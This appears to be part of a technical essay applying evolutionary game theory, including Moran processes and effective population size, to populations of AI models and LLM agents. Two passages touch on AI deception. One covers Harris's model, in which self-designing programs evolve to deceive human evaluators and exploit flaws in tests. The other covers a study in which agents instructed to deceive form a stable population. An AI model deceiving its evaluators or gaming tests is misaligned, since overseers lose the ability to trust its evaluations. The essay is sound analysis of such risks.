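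The results on clustering may differ because the subjects had different information. Lim and Neary told their subjects the payoffs of both groups, so a disappointed subject could work out who might join a protest. Mäs and Nax's subjects knew neither the network nor other people's payoffs. But the two designs also differ in other ways, and nobody has shown that information explains the different results.

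Errors were not equally likely in either experiment, and in at least one of them their frequency depended on the payoff lost by making them. This is reassuring for the running game, because errors that depend on the payoff lost make A's advantage larger. In a game like Lim and Neary's third, however, replacing equally likely errors with logit errors reverses the prediction.

Clustering of errors makes the waiting time much shorter only if one person's deviation makes others more likely to deviate, as in a successful protest. If people err independently of one another, the number who err in any one round has the same distribution whether or not each person tends to repeat an error.

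### What the error rates imply for weak selection and rare mutation

People here picked the better of two options more than 90% of the time, whereas they would have picked it about half the time if payoffs hardly affected behaviour. Under the logit rule, an error rate of 2.3% at a loss of 0.57 corresponds to a β of about 6.6, so with 20 players Nβ is about 130, far outside the range where weak-selection formulas apply.

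That β describes best replies, whereas most fixation formulas describe copying. Lim and Neary's subjects could not see who was doing well, because they saw only how many people had chosen each action and what they themselves had earned. Coordination games also make the two rules hard to tell apart. In the running game with ten players, choosing a best reply and adopting the type that earns more on average lead to different actions only when exactly four people play A and the person choosing currently plays B. A high rate of best replies is therefore almost equally good evidence that people copy the more successful type. The two-player public goods game would separate the rules, because a free-rider would contribute if choosing a best reply but not if copying the higher earner.

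Selection strength, β, also varies with the setting. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, found that subjects coordinated more often when the experimenters drew payoffs from a narrower range. They attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise, meaning imprecision in how people process payoffs. An analyst should therefore not apply β from one experiment to a game with a different range of payoffs.

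The assumption that mutation is rare fits the experiments no better. At the error rates in the two experiments, 4% and 7.6%, at least one of 20 people deviates in 56% and 79% of rounds respectively. If people who copy others explore this often, calculations that assume rare mutation will give the wrong population make-up and, with three or more types, may also give the wrong most common type.

### How much a session can show

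We can also use the measured error rates to estimate how long an experiment would need to run. For the next table, we assume that everyone plays the running game, starts at B, revises in every round and errs independently at a constant rate.

| Players | Error rate | Average wait to leave B, in rounds | Chance of leaving within 10 rounds | Within 200 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4% | 2,260 | 0.4% | 8% |
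| 10 | 7.6% | 207 | 5% | 62% |
| 20 | 4% | 1.9 million | 0.0005% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 7.6% | 16,000 | 0.06% | 1.2% |

The theory predicts that at least 95% of ten-round sessions will have no departures, so a session without one is very weak evidence against the theory. With 20 players, even 200 rounds without a departure provide little evidence. But with ten players and a 7.6% error rate, there would be only a 2% chance of seeing no departures in four sessions of 200 rounds if the theory were right.

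A better test would use groups of ten or fewer and several hundred rounds, with these features:

1. The experimenter assigns each group to a starting equilibrium at random, for example by changing the payoffs for the first few rounds. This deals with Al-Ubaydli's objection and lets the experimenter compare how long groups take to leave each equilibrium.
2. The game is one in which equal errors, logit errors and deliberate deviations predict different outcomes, and in which the starting point is not much closer to one of them.
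3. The experimenter estimates error rates in some groups and uses them to predict, in advance, how long other groups will take to leave. This tests the mechanism even if no group reaches its long-run state.
4. New subjects replace some of the old ones at regular intervals. Crawford notes that without new uncertainty or a turnover of players, learning will probably make the errors fade. Comparing groups with and without turnover would show whether fading errors cause lock-in.
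5. Some groups see what others earn and the rest do not, which would show whether people copy success when they can.

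## Counting the effective population of AI systems

In a laboratory session with 20 students, N is 20, but it is less clear what to count when the competitors are AI systems. A developer trains a model, runs many instances of it at once and later replaces it with a successor. Here a copy is one running instance, and a lineage is a model together with its descendants. If five lineages run a million copies each, N could be five or five million. In the running game at w = 0.1 with rare mutation, the population spends 51% of its time at A if N is five, and practically all of it if N is five million.

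### Effective population size

Biologists handle such cases with Ne, the size of an ideal population with the same amount of drift. The ideal is usually a Wright–Fisher population of equally fit types, in which the change in a type's share x over one generation has variance x(1−x)/N. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, derive a formula for populations of constant size in which each individual has one parent:

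Ne = (N − 1)/σ²,

where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring per individual. In the Wright–Fisher process σ² is about 1, so Ne is about N. If a few individuals leave most of the offspring, σ² is large and Ne is small. If everyone leaves exactly one, σ² is zero and there is no drift.

Deffner and colleagues apply this to culture, where a person's "offspring" are the people who learn from them. If only R randomly chosen people act as teachers in each generation, then σ² = (N−1)/R, so Ne = R whatever N is. For example, if a thousand people all learn from the same five, their effective population size is five.

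Past drops in population size also lower Ne. Over several generations, Ne is roughly the harmonic mean of the population sizes, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. In an example from Deffner and colleagues, a population of 1,000 people that had shrunk to ten people ten generations earlier has an Ne of about 92.

### When many copies change together

A huge population can have a tiny Ne if one individual's offspring sometimes replace a large part of it. *Exchangeable coalescents beyond the Cannings class* describes such a model, which generalises one by Eldon and Wakeley. In each step, the offspring of one random individual replace a randomly chosen fraction y of the population. Most individuals leave one offspring, some leave none and one leaves about yN, so σ² is about y²N and Ne is about 1/y². With y = 20%, Ne is about 25 per step, whether the population has a thousand members or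 a billion. Five steps replace as many individuals as the population contains, and Ne measured over that period is about five.

Genes that exist in many copies can drift quickly for a similar reason. A single set of human chromosomes carries about 150 copies of the genes for ribosomal RNA, which is part of the machinery that makes proteins. Cells sometimes overwrite one copy with another, so a single copy can leave many descendants in the same individual. This speeds up drift, which we would otherwise expect to be much slower than in a single-copy gene, because a new variant has to spread among the copies within an individual and then among individuals. *The paradox of extremely fast evolution driven by genetic drift* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of copies by the variance in their number of descendants to get an effective number of copies per individual.

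For mice and humans, they estimate that this number is below one and that drift is up to 100 times as strong as for single-copy genes. In its assessment, the journal called the support for their account incomplete because the model leaves out plausible biological limits and the data analysis has technical problems. Selection may therefore explain some of the speed. It is still mathematically true that frequent overwriting can cancel the effect of having many copies.

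### From five million copies to five lineages

A model release is an extreme case of overwriting. Suppose a developer replaces a lineage's million copies with a new version based on one of them. That copy leaves a million descendants and the other 999,999 leave none, so σ² is 999,999 and Ne is exactly one. Any differences that built up among the copies are lost unless the developer carries them over.

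Each lineage then behaves as a single unit. Suppose that in each step one random lineage replaces its type with another lineage's, perhaps because its developer imitates a rival. With five equally large lineages, Ne is about two when measured over five such steps. If all five instead copied randomly chosen lineages at the same time, as in the Wright–Fisher process, Ne would be five. Either way, drift between lineages depends on about five units rather than five million.

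The variance formula can easily give the wrong answer here. In one step, a million copies leave two successors each, a million leave none and three million leave one, so σ² is 0.4. With N = 5,000,000, the formula gives an Ne of 12.5 million. But it assumes types are scattered at random among individuals, whereas all the copies in a lineage have the same type and change together. If we count lineages as the individuals, σ² is still 0.4 but N is 5, so Ne is 10 over one step and 2 over five steps.

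The best simple guide to N is the number of independent decisions about which type to run. Types gain or lose share when a developer adopts a rival's type, when a lineage ends or when users switch. Releases alone do not cause drift between lineages, because all types keep their shares if every developer replaces its model with a successor of the same type. A large customer that moves a million copies with a single contract counts as one decision. If five million users choose independently, the shares will hardly drift.

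### Copies, lineages, market shares and Ne

These quantities are easy to confuse. Suppose that five lineages have 50%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 5% of five million copies.

| Quantity | Value | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies | 5,000,000 | how many instances are running |
| Lineages | 5 | how many separate lines of descent exist |
| Effective number of lineages, 1/Σp² | 2.9 | how concentrated the copies are now |
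| Ne | depends on turnover | how strongly the shares drift |

In this formula, p is a lineage's share of all copies, and Σp² is the chance that two copies chosen at random belong to the same lineage, here 34%. The inverse, 1/Σp², is the number of equally large lineages that would give the same chance.

Market shares measure how concentrated a population is at one moment, but Ne depends on how the shares change. If long contracts froze the shares in the example, there would be no drift and Ne would be infinite. If all users moved together to one randomly chosen lineage every year, Ne would be one, even if the five lineages started with equal shares.

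Growth separates the two measures further. Deffner and colleagues describe two parents of different types who produce a large number of offspring at random. Two random offspring have a good chance of sharing a parent, so the "inbreeding" version of Ne is low. But each type keeps close to half of the population, so the "variance" version is high. The two versions agree when the population size is constant. Because copies of AI systems can multiply quickly, forecasting each type's share of the population requires the variance version.

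### The running game with three lineages

Earlier calculations left out games between a player and itself. This is reasonable for individuals but not always for lineages, because two copies of the same model can meet, for example when two companies' agents negotiate. When there are very few lineages, including these games can change which type does better.

The next table compares the two assumptions for three equally large lineages, using the Moran process with w = 0.1, fitness = 1 + w × payoff and rare mutation. We calculated the values ourselves rather than taking them from published work. In the last column, copies meet at random, so a third of each copy's meetings are with its own lineage.

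| | No play within a lineage | Play within a lineage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs with one A lineage | A earns 1, B earns 2.5 | A earns 2.33, B earns 2.67 |
| Payoffs with two A lineages | A earns 3, B earns 2 | A earns 3.67, B earns 2.33 |
| Lone A takes over | 31.4% | 33.9% |
| Lone B takes over | 32.9% | 31.4% |
| Share of time at A | 49% | 52% |

When copies never play their own lineage, B is slightly ahead, as it is whenever N is below 4. When they also play their own lineage, A is slightly ahead, because a lone A lineage earns 5 in a third of its meetings. Its fixation probability is then above the neutral benchmark of 33.3%. The lead passes from B to A when about 12% of a copy's meetings are with its own lineage, if the other meetings are spread evenly. If 90% of a copy's meetings are with its own lineage, as might happen when a company's agents work mainly with one another, A's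 share of the time rises to 56%.

These figures are all close to 50%, so with three lineages and weak selection the payoffs do little to predict the winner. An analyst who counted three million copies as separate individuals would wrongly conclude that A is almost certain to win and that a population now at B will stay there for any realistic period.

### The case for a larger population

Copies of the same model can behave differently because users fine-tune them (train them further on other data), write different prompts and let agents build up memories. Other users can copy the fine-tuned models, prompts and memories, so the differences are heritable and can spread without a new release.

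In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. They used the models' records to link them to their parents. The resulting family trees differ greatly in size and shape. If each of these models could gain or lose users separately, N might be in the hundreds of thousands.

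But Ne is probably far lower than the count of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had a family of 147 models at the time: the original, 18 direct children and 128 later descendants. All 128 came from two of the children. Thirteen of the 18 children were quantisations, which store a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and these add little new behaviour. When a few models supply most of the copies, σ² is high, which lowers Ne. Deffner and colleagues found the same effect in simulated social networks, where a few very well-connected individuals made Ne substantially smaller than N. The repository also covers only public models, and many widely used models are closed.

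New base models can also create bottlenecks. Suppose that a million fine-tuned variants compete for nine generations, and in the tenth, developers choose five of them as the starting points for all later variants. The harmonic mean of the population sizes over these ten generations gives an Ne of about 50. If fine-tuned behaviour never reaches the next base model, the new release erases it.

Different traits in the same population can therefore have different effective sizes, as Deffner and colleagues point out for culture. A habit that users pass on through prompts might have an Ne in the thousands, while one that comes from the training of a few base models has an Ne of about five.

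### The case against any Moran model

One could object that AI development does not resemble a Moran process, whatever N is. The process assumes that new types arise without regard to whether they will succeed, that individuals are removed at random, and that each new individual inherits its whole type from one parent.

Developers usually have a purpose in mind when they change a model. The family trees contain evidence of this. If changes were random and independent, a model would be more similar to its parent than to its sibling, because one round of changes separates it from its parent and two rounds separate it from its sibling. Laufer and colleagues found the reverse among fine-tuned models, which suggests that siblings tend to change in the same direction. Languages narrowed towards English, for example, and licences became more permissive. (They compared the models' descriptions, not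 how the models behave.)

This kind of bias can matter more than the details of the game. With three lineages and no play within a lineage, A's share of the time is 49%. If developers try A twice as often as B, it rises to 66%, a much larger change than adding play within a lineage produces.

Developers also test models and discard the ones that do badly, so selection may be strong. By the rule of thumb for Ns, drift dominates among five lineages only if they differ in fitness by less than about 20%. If one design is far better than the others and developers can see that it is, a small N will do little to help the worse ones survive. Developers who can work out how a different design would perform are better described by best-reply or introspection models than by copying models.

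Finally, lineages learn from one another. *Data Pollination* (Xie, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the output of some models ends up online and then in the training data of others. In experiments with 320 language models, this exchange reduced the deterioration that occurs when a single lineage keeps training on its own output, and diversity among the models helped prevent that deterioration. Developers also merge models, and this is much more common around language models than around vision models, according to a newsletter post by manlius about the Model Atlas, a map of public models by Horwitz and colleagues. A merged model may inherit part of its behaviour from each of several parents, and a process that copies whole types cannot represent this. Exchange can also reduce the number of independent units, so that Ne for a trait would be one if every lineage learned it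 from the same source.

These objections apply more to the Moran process than to the claim that N is small. When only a few developers decide what to build, chance still affects which designs they try and which projects fail.

### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, makes directed design the starting point. In this model, AI programs design their own successors, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. The possible programs form an infinite tree, so no program ever appears twice. Let Q_nm be the probability that program m designs program n, and let f_m be the fitness that humans assign to m. The amount of program n in the next generation is then

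y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t),

and dividing by the total gives its share.

A program's long-run success depends on its lineage exponent, Harris's term for the average growth factor per generation of its descendants over the very long run. For example, suppose program X has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program Y and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If X and Y start in equal amounts, X's lineage leads by 3 to 2 after one generation, but Y's leads by 4 to 3 after two and eventually takes over. Average fitness can also fall if each program can design only one successor and each successor is less fit than the last.

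Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only ever reproduces itself. Under these conditions, if fitness is the sum of usefulness and success at deceiving human evaluators, and programs can approach the maximum of both, then usefulness and deception both rise to their maximum. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, but notes that programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests.

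The model has no drift, so if a program has a 1% chance of designing a certain successor, exactly 1% of its offspring are of that kind. With five lineages that each produce one design per generation, a design with a 1% chance in each would appear in only about 5% of generations, and it could then die out before spreading. Under the Moran process, a single newcomer with a 10% fitness advantage replaces four others only 24% of the time.

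Drift would also undermine the result about locked copies. In Harris's infinite population, unlocked programs can shrink to a tiny share and still keep exploring, and a much fitter design can grow from that share. With only five lineages, the smallest share above zero is 20%, so unlocked programs can easily disappear. Suppose that all programs are equally fit for a while, that Wright–Fisher sampling picks the parents, and that unlocked programs produce locked copies 10% of the time. The expected number of unlocked lineages after t generations is 5 × 0.9^t, so after 44 generations there is less than a 5% chance that any remain. Once none remain, only the existing locked programs compete, until one takes over and evolution stops, possibly well below the highest reachable fitness.

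Similarly, deception would not be certain to reach its maximum. This is limited reassurance, because drift also weakens selection for usefulness and can make a deceptive type dominant even when evaluators do not reward deception.

Harris notes that the model omits, among other things, strategic interaction between lineages and the merging of code. A finite-population game can model the interaction and the drift, but it would need Harris's directed design to describe where new types come from.

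### Choosing N

For a particular forecast, one can choose N as follows.

1. Name the trait and what carries it, such as a base model, a fine-tuned version, a prompt or a memory.
2. Find out what makes the carrier change and how many copies change together. Use the number of independent decisions as a first estimate of N.
3. If there are records of past shares, check the estimate by dividing x(1−x) by the variance of the change per period. A type with a share of about 20% that typically moves by ten percentage points gives 0.16/0.01, or an Ne of 16. This requires a trait that does not affect success, since selection also moves shares.
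4. Find out how often copies meet their own lineage, and calculate the payoffs accordingly.
5. Repeat the analysis with the lowest and highest plausible N. If the predicted winner changes, report both results.
6. If developers mostly compare designs directly or combine them, use a model that includes this instead of adjusting N.

For today's AI systems, an analyst would have to estimate or guess much of the input. The main gaps are:

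- how many copies of each model are running, which developers rarely publish;
- each lineage's share of those copies over time, for which downloads and revenue are poor substitutes;
- how quickly users move to a new release, and how many copies a single customer's decision moves;
- the ancestry of closed models, and of the many public models whose records, as manlius points out, leave out their parents;
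- how similarly related models behave, since models with a common ancestor can diverge and unrelated ones can become alike;
- how much behaviour passes from prompts, memories and fine-tuned versions into later base models, or from one lineage to another;
- how often copies interact with their own lineage.

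## Reading Moran-process studies of language-model agents

Several research groups have put language models into evolutionary simulations to see which behaviours would spread. Some of these simulations have only a dozen players, so drift strongly influences who wins, and the resulting percentages mean little without a neutral benchmark.

### Twelve players with three attitudes

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. The prompt told the model to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, an instruction Willis and colleagues call the attitude. Each model wrote 25 strategies per attitude in ordinary language,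 and GPT-4o turned them all into code.

They repeated this with three styles of prompt. "Default" describes the game directly. "Refine" also has the model criticise and rewrite its own strategy. "Prose" disguises the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation.

Twelve players then enter a Moran process. Each has an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude and plays 1,000 rounds against every other player, drawing one of its attitude's 25 strategies at random for each match. Fitness is the total payoff, which corresponds to w = 1. The process runs until one attitude remains. Willis and colleagues ran it 100 times per condition, starting with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral players (8:2:2). In some conditions, each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. This noise is not mutation, because it never changes a player's attitude.

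Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the method to four newer models (GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), with 500 runs per condition. In this version, each developer's own model wrote the code for its strategies, so differences between models may partly come from differences in coding.

### Comparing the results with the starting shares

The neutral benchmark for each attitude is its starting share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt gave these results, in the order aggressive/cooperative/neutral:

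| Starting numbers | Neutral benchmark | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4:4:4 | 33/33/33% | 2/49/49% | 24/40/36% |
| 8:2:2 | 67/17/17% | 12/47/41% | 60/23/17% |

The 60% for aggression in the last row is below the 67% that drift alone would have produced. With 500 runs the standard error is about two percentage points, so the gap is about three standard errors. Selection still opposes aggression, but much less strongly than it does without noise. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise can hide aggression, because a player cannot tell whether an opponent defected deliberately or by accident.

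Cooperative and neutral split evenly because they are almost equally fit, so the outcome between them depends on drift. Claude's strategies of both kinds cooperate in at least 99% of moves when they meet each other or their own kind, and in about 30% of moves against aggressive strategies. The result of 2/49/49 is therefore best read as 98% for the two non-aggressive attitudes combined, against a benchmark of 67%.

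Zúñiga Bolívar reports that, when populations started with equal numbers of each attitude and there was no noise, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Its lead over neutral is clearly too large to be sampling error around an even split in only three of the ten: GPT-5.4 Mini with Refine (70% to 26%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Prose (47% to 30%) and Refine (47% to 32%). In the first, the two attitudes do differ, since cooperative strategies earn 2.85 per round with each other but only 2.31 against neutral ones. The result for aggression is firmer, because aggression finished below 33% in all 12 combinations.

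The starting mix also affects whether a comparison can detect differences between models. From equal numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended 4% aggressive and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 2% aggressive, which Zúñiga Bolívar takes as a sign that the disposition is stable across generations. But from 8:2:2 the figures were 36% and 12%, a gap of almost five standard errors. This gap doesn't show up from equal numbers because aggression nearly always loses from there with either model.

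Zúñiga Bolívar also concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with the model's developer. The prompt seems to matter about as much. Starting from an 8:2:2 mix without noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 12% aggressive with the default prompt, 32% with Prose and 59% with Refine.

The error of two points covers only the randomness of the Moran runs. Each model wrote a single set of 75 strategies per prompt. A second set might have behaved differently, and more runs would not reduce that uncertainty. An erratum to the paper gives some idea of this risk. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets originally contained 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75, and completing them changed the most common outcome with Refine from neutral to cooperative.

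### Predicting the runs from the payoffs

When cooperative and neutral strategies behave alike, we can treat them as one type and put the published average payoffs into the exact fixation formula. For the default prompt without noise, the formula gives these chances that the aggressive attitude takes over:

| Model | From 4 of 12: formula | Simulated | From 8 of 12: formula | Simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
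| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 2% | 26% | 24% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.9% | 4% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 14% | 61% | 66% |

The match is close for the first three models. For GPT-4o, the larger sampling error of 100 runs could explain the gaps. (GPT-4o's published shares for the 8:2:2 start add up to 102%, so at least one is slightly wrong.) In these cases, the Moran simulation adds little information beyond the payoff table.

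GPT-4o's aggressive strategies do better against each other than the other strategies do against them, so the game is a coordination game. With eight aggressive players out of 12, both types earn the same. Willis and colleagues infer from the match between the simulated 66% and the starting share that aggression has neither an advantage nor a disadvantage at that mix. They are right about payoffs, but the formula gives a 61% chance of takeover, below the neutral 67%. The number of aggressive players also fluctuates, and they earn less than the others whenever it drops below eight. A hundred runs are too few to distinguish 61% from 67%.

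### What other evolutionary studies leave out

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, let agents read each other's code and rewrite their own between rounds. All the agents used the model Kimi-K2, but some were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured the average payoffs for each pairing and put them into the replicator equation. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-honest population and an all-deceptive one were both stable.

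The replicator equation leaves out drift and mutation, so it cannot give the probability that a small population ends up in each stable state, or how long it stays there. The boundary between the two basins of attraction is also uncertain, because the payoffs come from ten independent runs per pairing.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied cultural evolution, in which later agents adopt behaviour from earlier ones. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, the agents in this study played a game in which they donated to others based on reputation, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The game includes reputation, which the Moran studies lack, but a ranking of models does not show how much the outcomes would vary by chance in a small population.

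Mutation appears in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, where the 2026 study sets language models' play beside the rare-mutation recipe for a population of 100 under the Fermi rule. Mutation is also part of a much larger simulation, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. It has 512 users, each with one of three models and either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction. Users copy the model and instruction of more successful users under the Fermi rule with β = 1, and each of the two has a 0.25% chance of mutating per generation. That makes about 2.6 mutations per generation, so lost types soon return, and average frequencies are the right measure. After 2,000 generations, the share of users with the collective instruction was:

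| Players per game | Public goods | Collective risk | Common resource |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

Half of the possible types are collective and mutation favours no type, so the neutral benchmark for the collective share is 50%. The share exceeds this only in the common-resource game with four players. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, because some groups of four consist entirely of collective users by chance, and these groups do well.

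The population is 512 in both rows, so the table shows the effect of the number of players per game, not of population size. Changing the number of players also changes the incentives. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The number of players may also explain part of the contrast with the Moran studies, where each match has two players and a strategy can retaliate against a particular opponent.

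### Conventions in groups of different sizes

The best evidence on the effect of population size comes from naming games, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. In Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, each agent remembers its last five meetings, earns 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing either word for every possible memory, which let them simulate large populations with little compute.

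Chance strongly influenced the outcome in small groups, but above some size every population that reached agreement chose the same word. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With one pair, Llama agents leaned towards one word individually but towards the other in groups of six or more.

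*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) treats neutral drift as the null model for such agreement. Each agent has a probability for every label. A speaker sends m labels drawn from its probabilities, and the listener moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the label frequencies in the message. With m = 1 and α = 1, the listener copies one label, much as in a neutral Moran process. The balance between a weak bias and drift depends on mN/α, which takes the place of N in Nw. Drift is therefore weaker when messages are longer and stronger when listeners adapt faster. In experiments with GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat", the winning label varied between runs with eight agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

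A large group can still get stuck in the wrong state if it starts there. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed each agent everyone else's opinion and asked for its own. The chance of choosing the first of two opinions was close to

P = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1],

where m is the first opinion's share minus the second's, β measures conformity and h the agent's own bias. This is the logit rule in different notation. If β is large enough and h small enough, a group can remain for a long time with an opinion that its members would not have reached from an even start. More than 60% of about 100 opinion pairs met this condition for the model Gemma 3 27B. As in a coordination game with noisy best replies, the expected wait to leave such a state grows exponentially with group size. Size makes the outcome more predictable,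 but only for someone who also knows the starting point.

Who talks to whom seems to matter less for which word the agents settle on. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, 40 had the same winner on every network. In the other two, the other word won on sparse networks, and this reversal grew stronger as N increased.

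### What carries over to deployed systems

The payoff comparisons in the Moran studies carry over to deployment better than the percentages, which depend on choices that have no counterpart there. A population of twelve is convenient for a simulation, but in a real market N would have to be based on the number of independent decisions about which model or instructions to use. If GPT-4o's payoffs stay the same and two-thirds of the population still starts out aggressive, the formula gives aggression a 61% chance of taking over at N = 12, 27% at N = 120 and 1% at N = 1,200.

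Selection strength matters as much. The simulations set fitness equal to payoff, but customers also choose models for their price, speed and reputation, so payoff may affect fitness less in practice. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's payoffs and eight of the 12 players initially aggressive, the chance that aggression takes over rises from 13% to 56% when fitness is instead 1 + 0.1 × payoff.

Without mutation, the Moran studies measure which attitude takes over the population first, and this depends on the starting mix. If mutation between aggressive and non-aggressive players were rare and equally likely in both directions, the starting mix would not matter in the long run. A population of 12 with GPT-4o's payoffs would then be all aggressive 30% of the time, although aggression won 66% of the runs that started from an 8:2:2 mix. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's payoffs, the population would be all aggressive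 0.5% of the time.

The fixed strategies are a harder problem because no formula can correct for them. Each attitude keeps the same 25 strategies, while real developers and users would rewrite a strategy that kept losing. Zúñiga Bolívar's results with Refine suggest that one round of rewriting can make aggression much more competitive. The choice of game also matters, since Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found two stable outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma but only one in the coin game. A forecast for agents that negotiate contracts or share a computing budget would need payoffs measured in that setting, with the models and prompts people use there.
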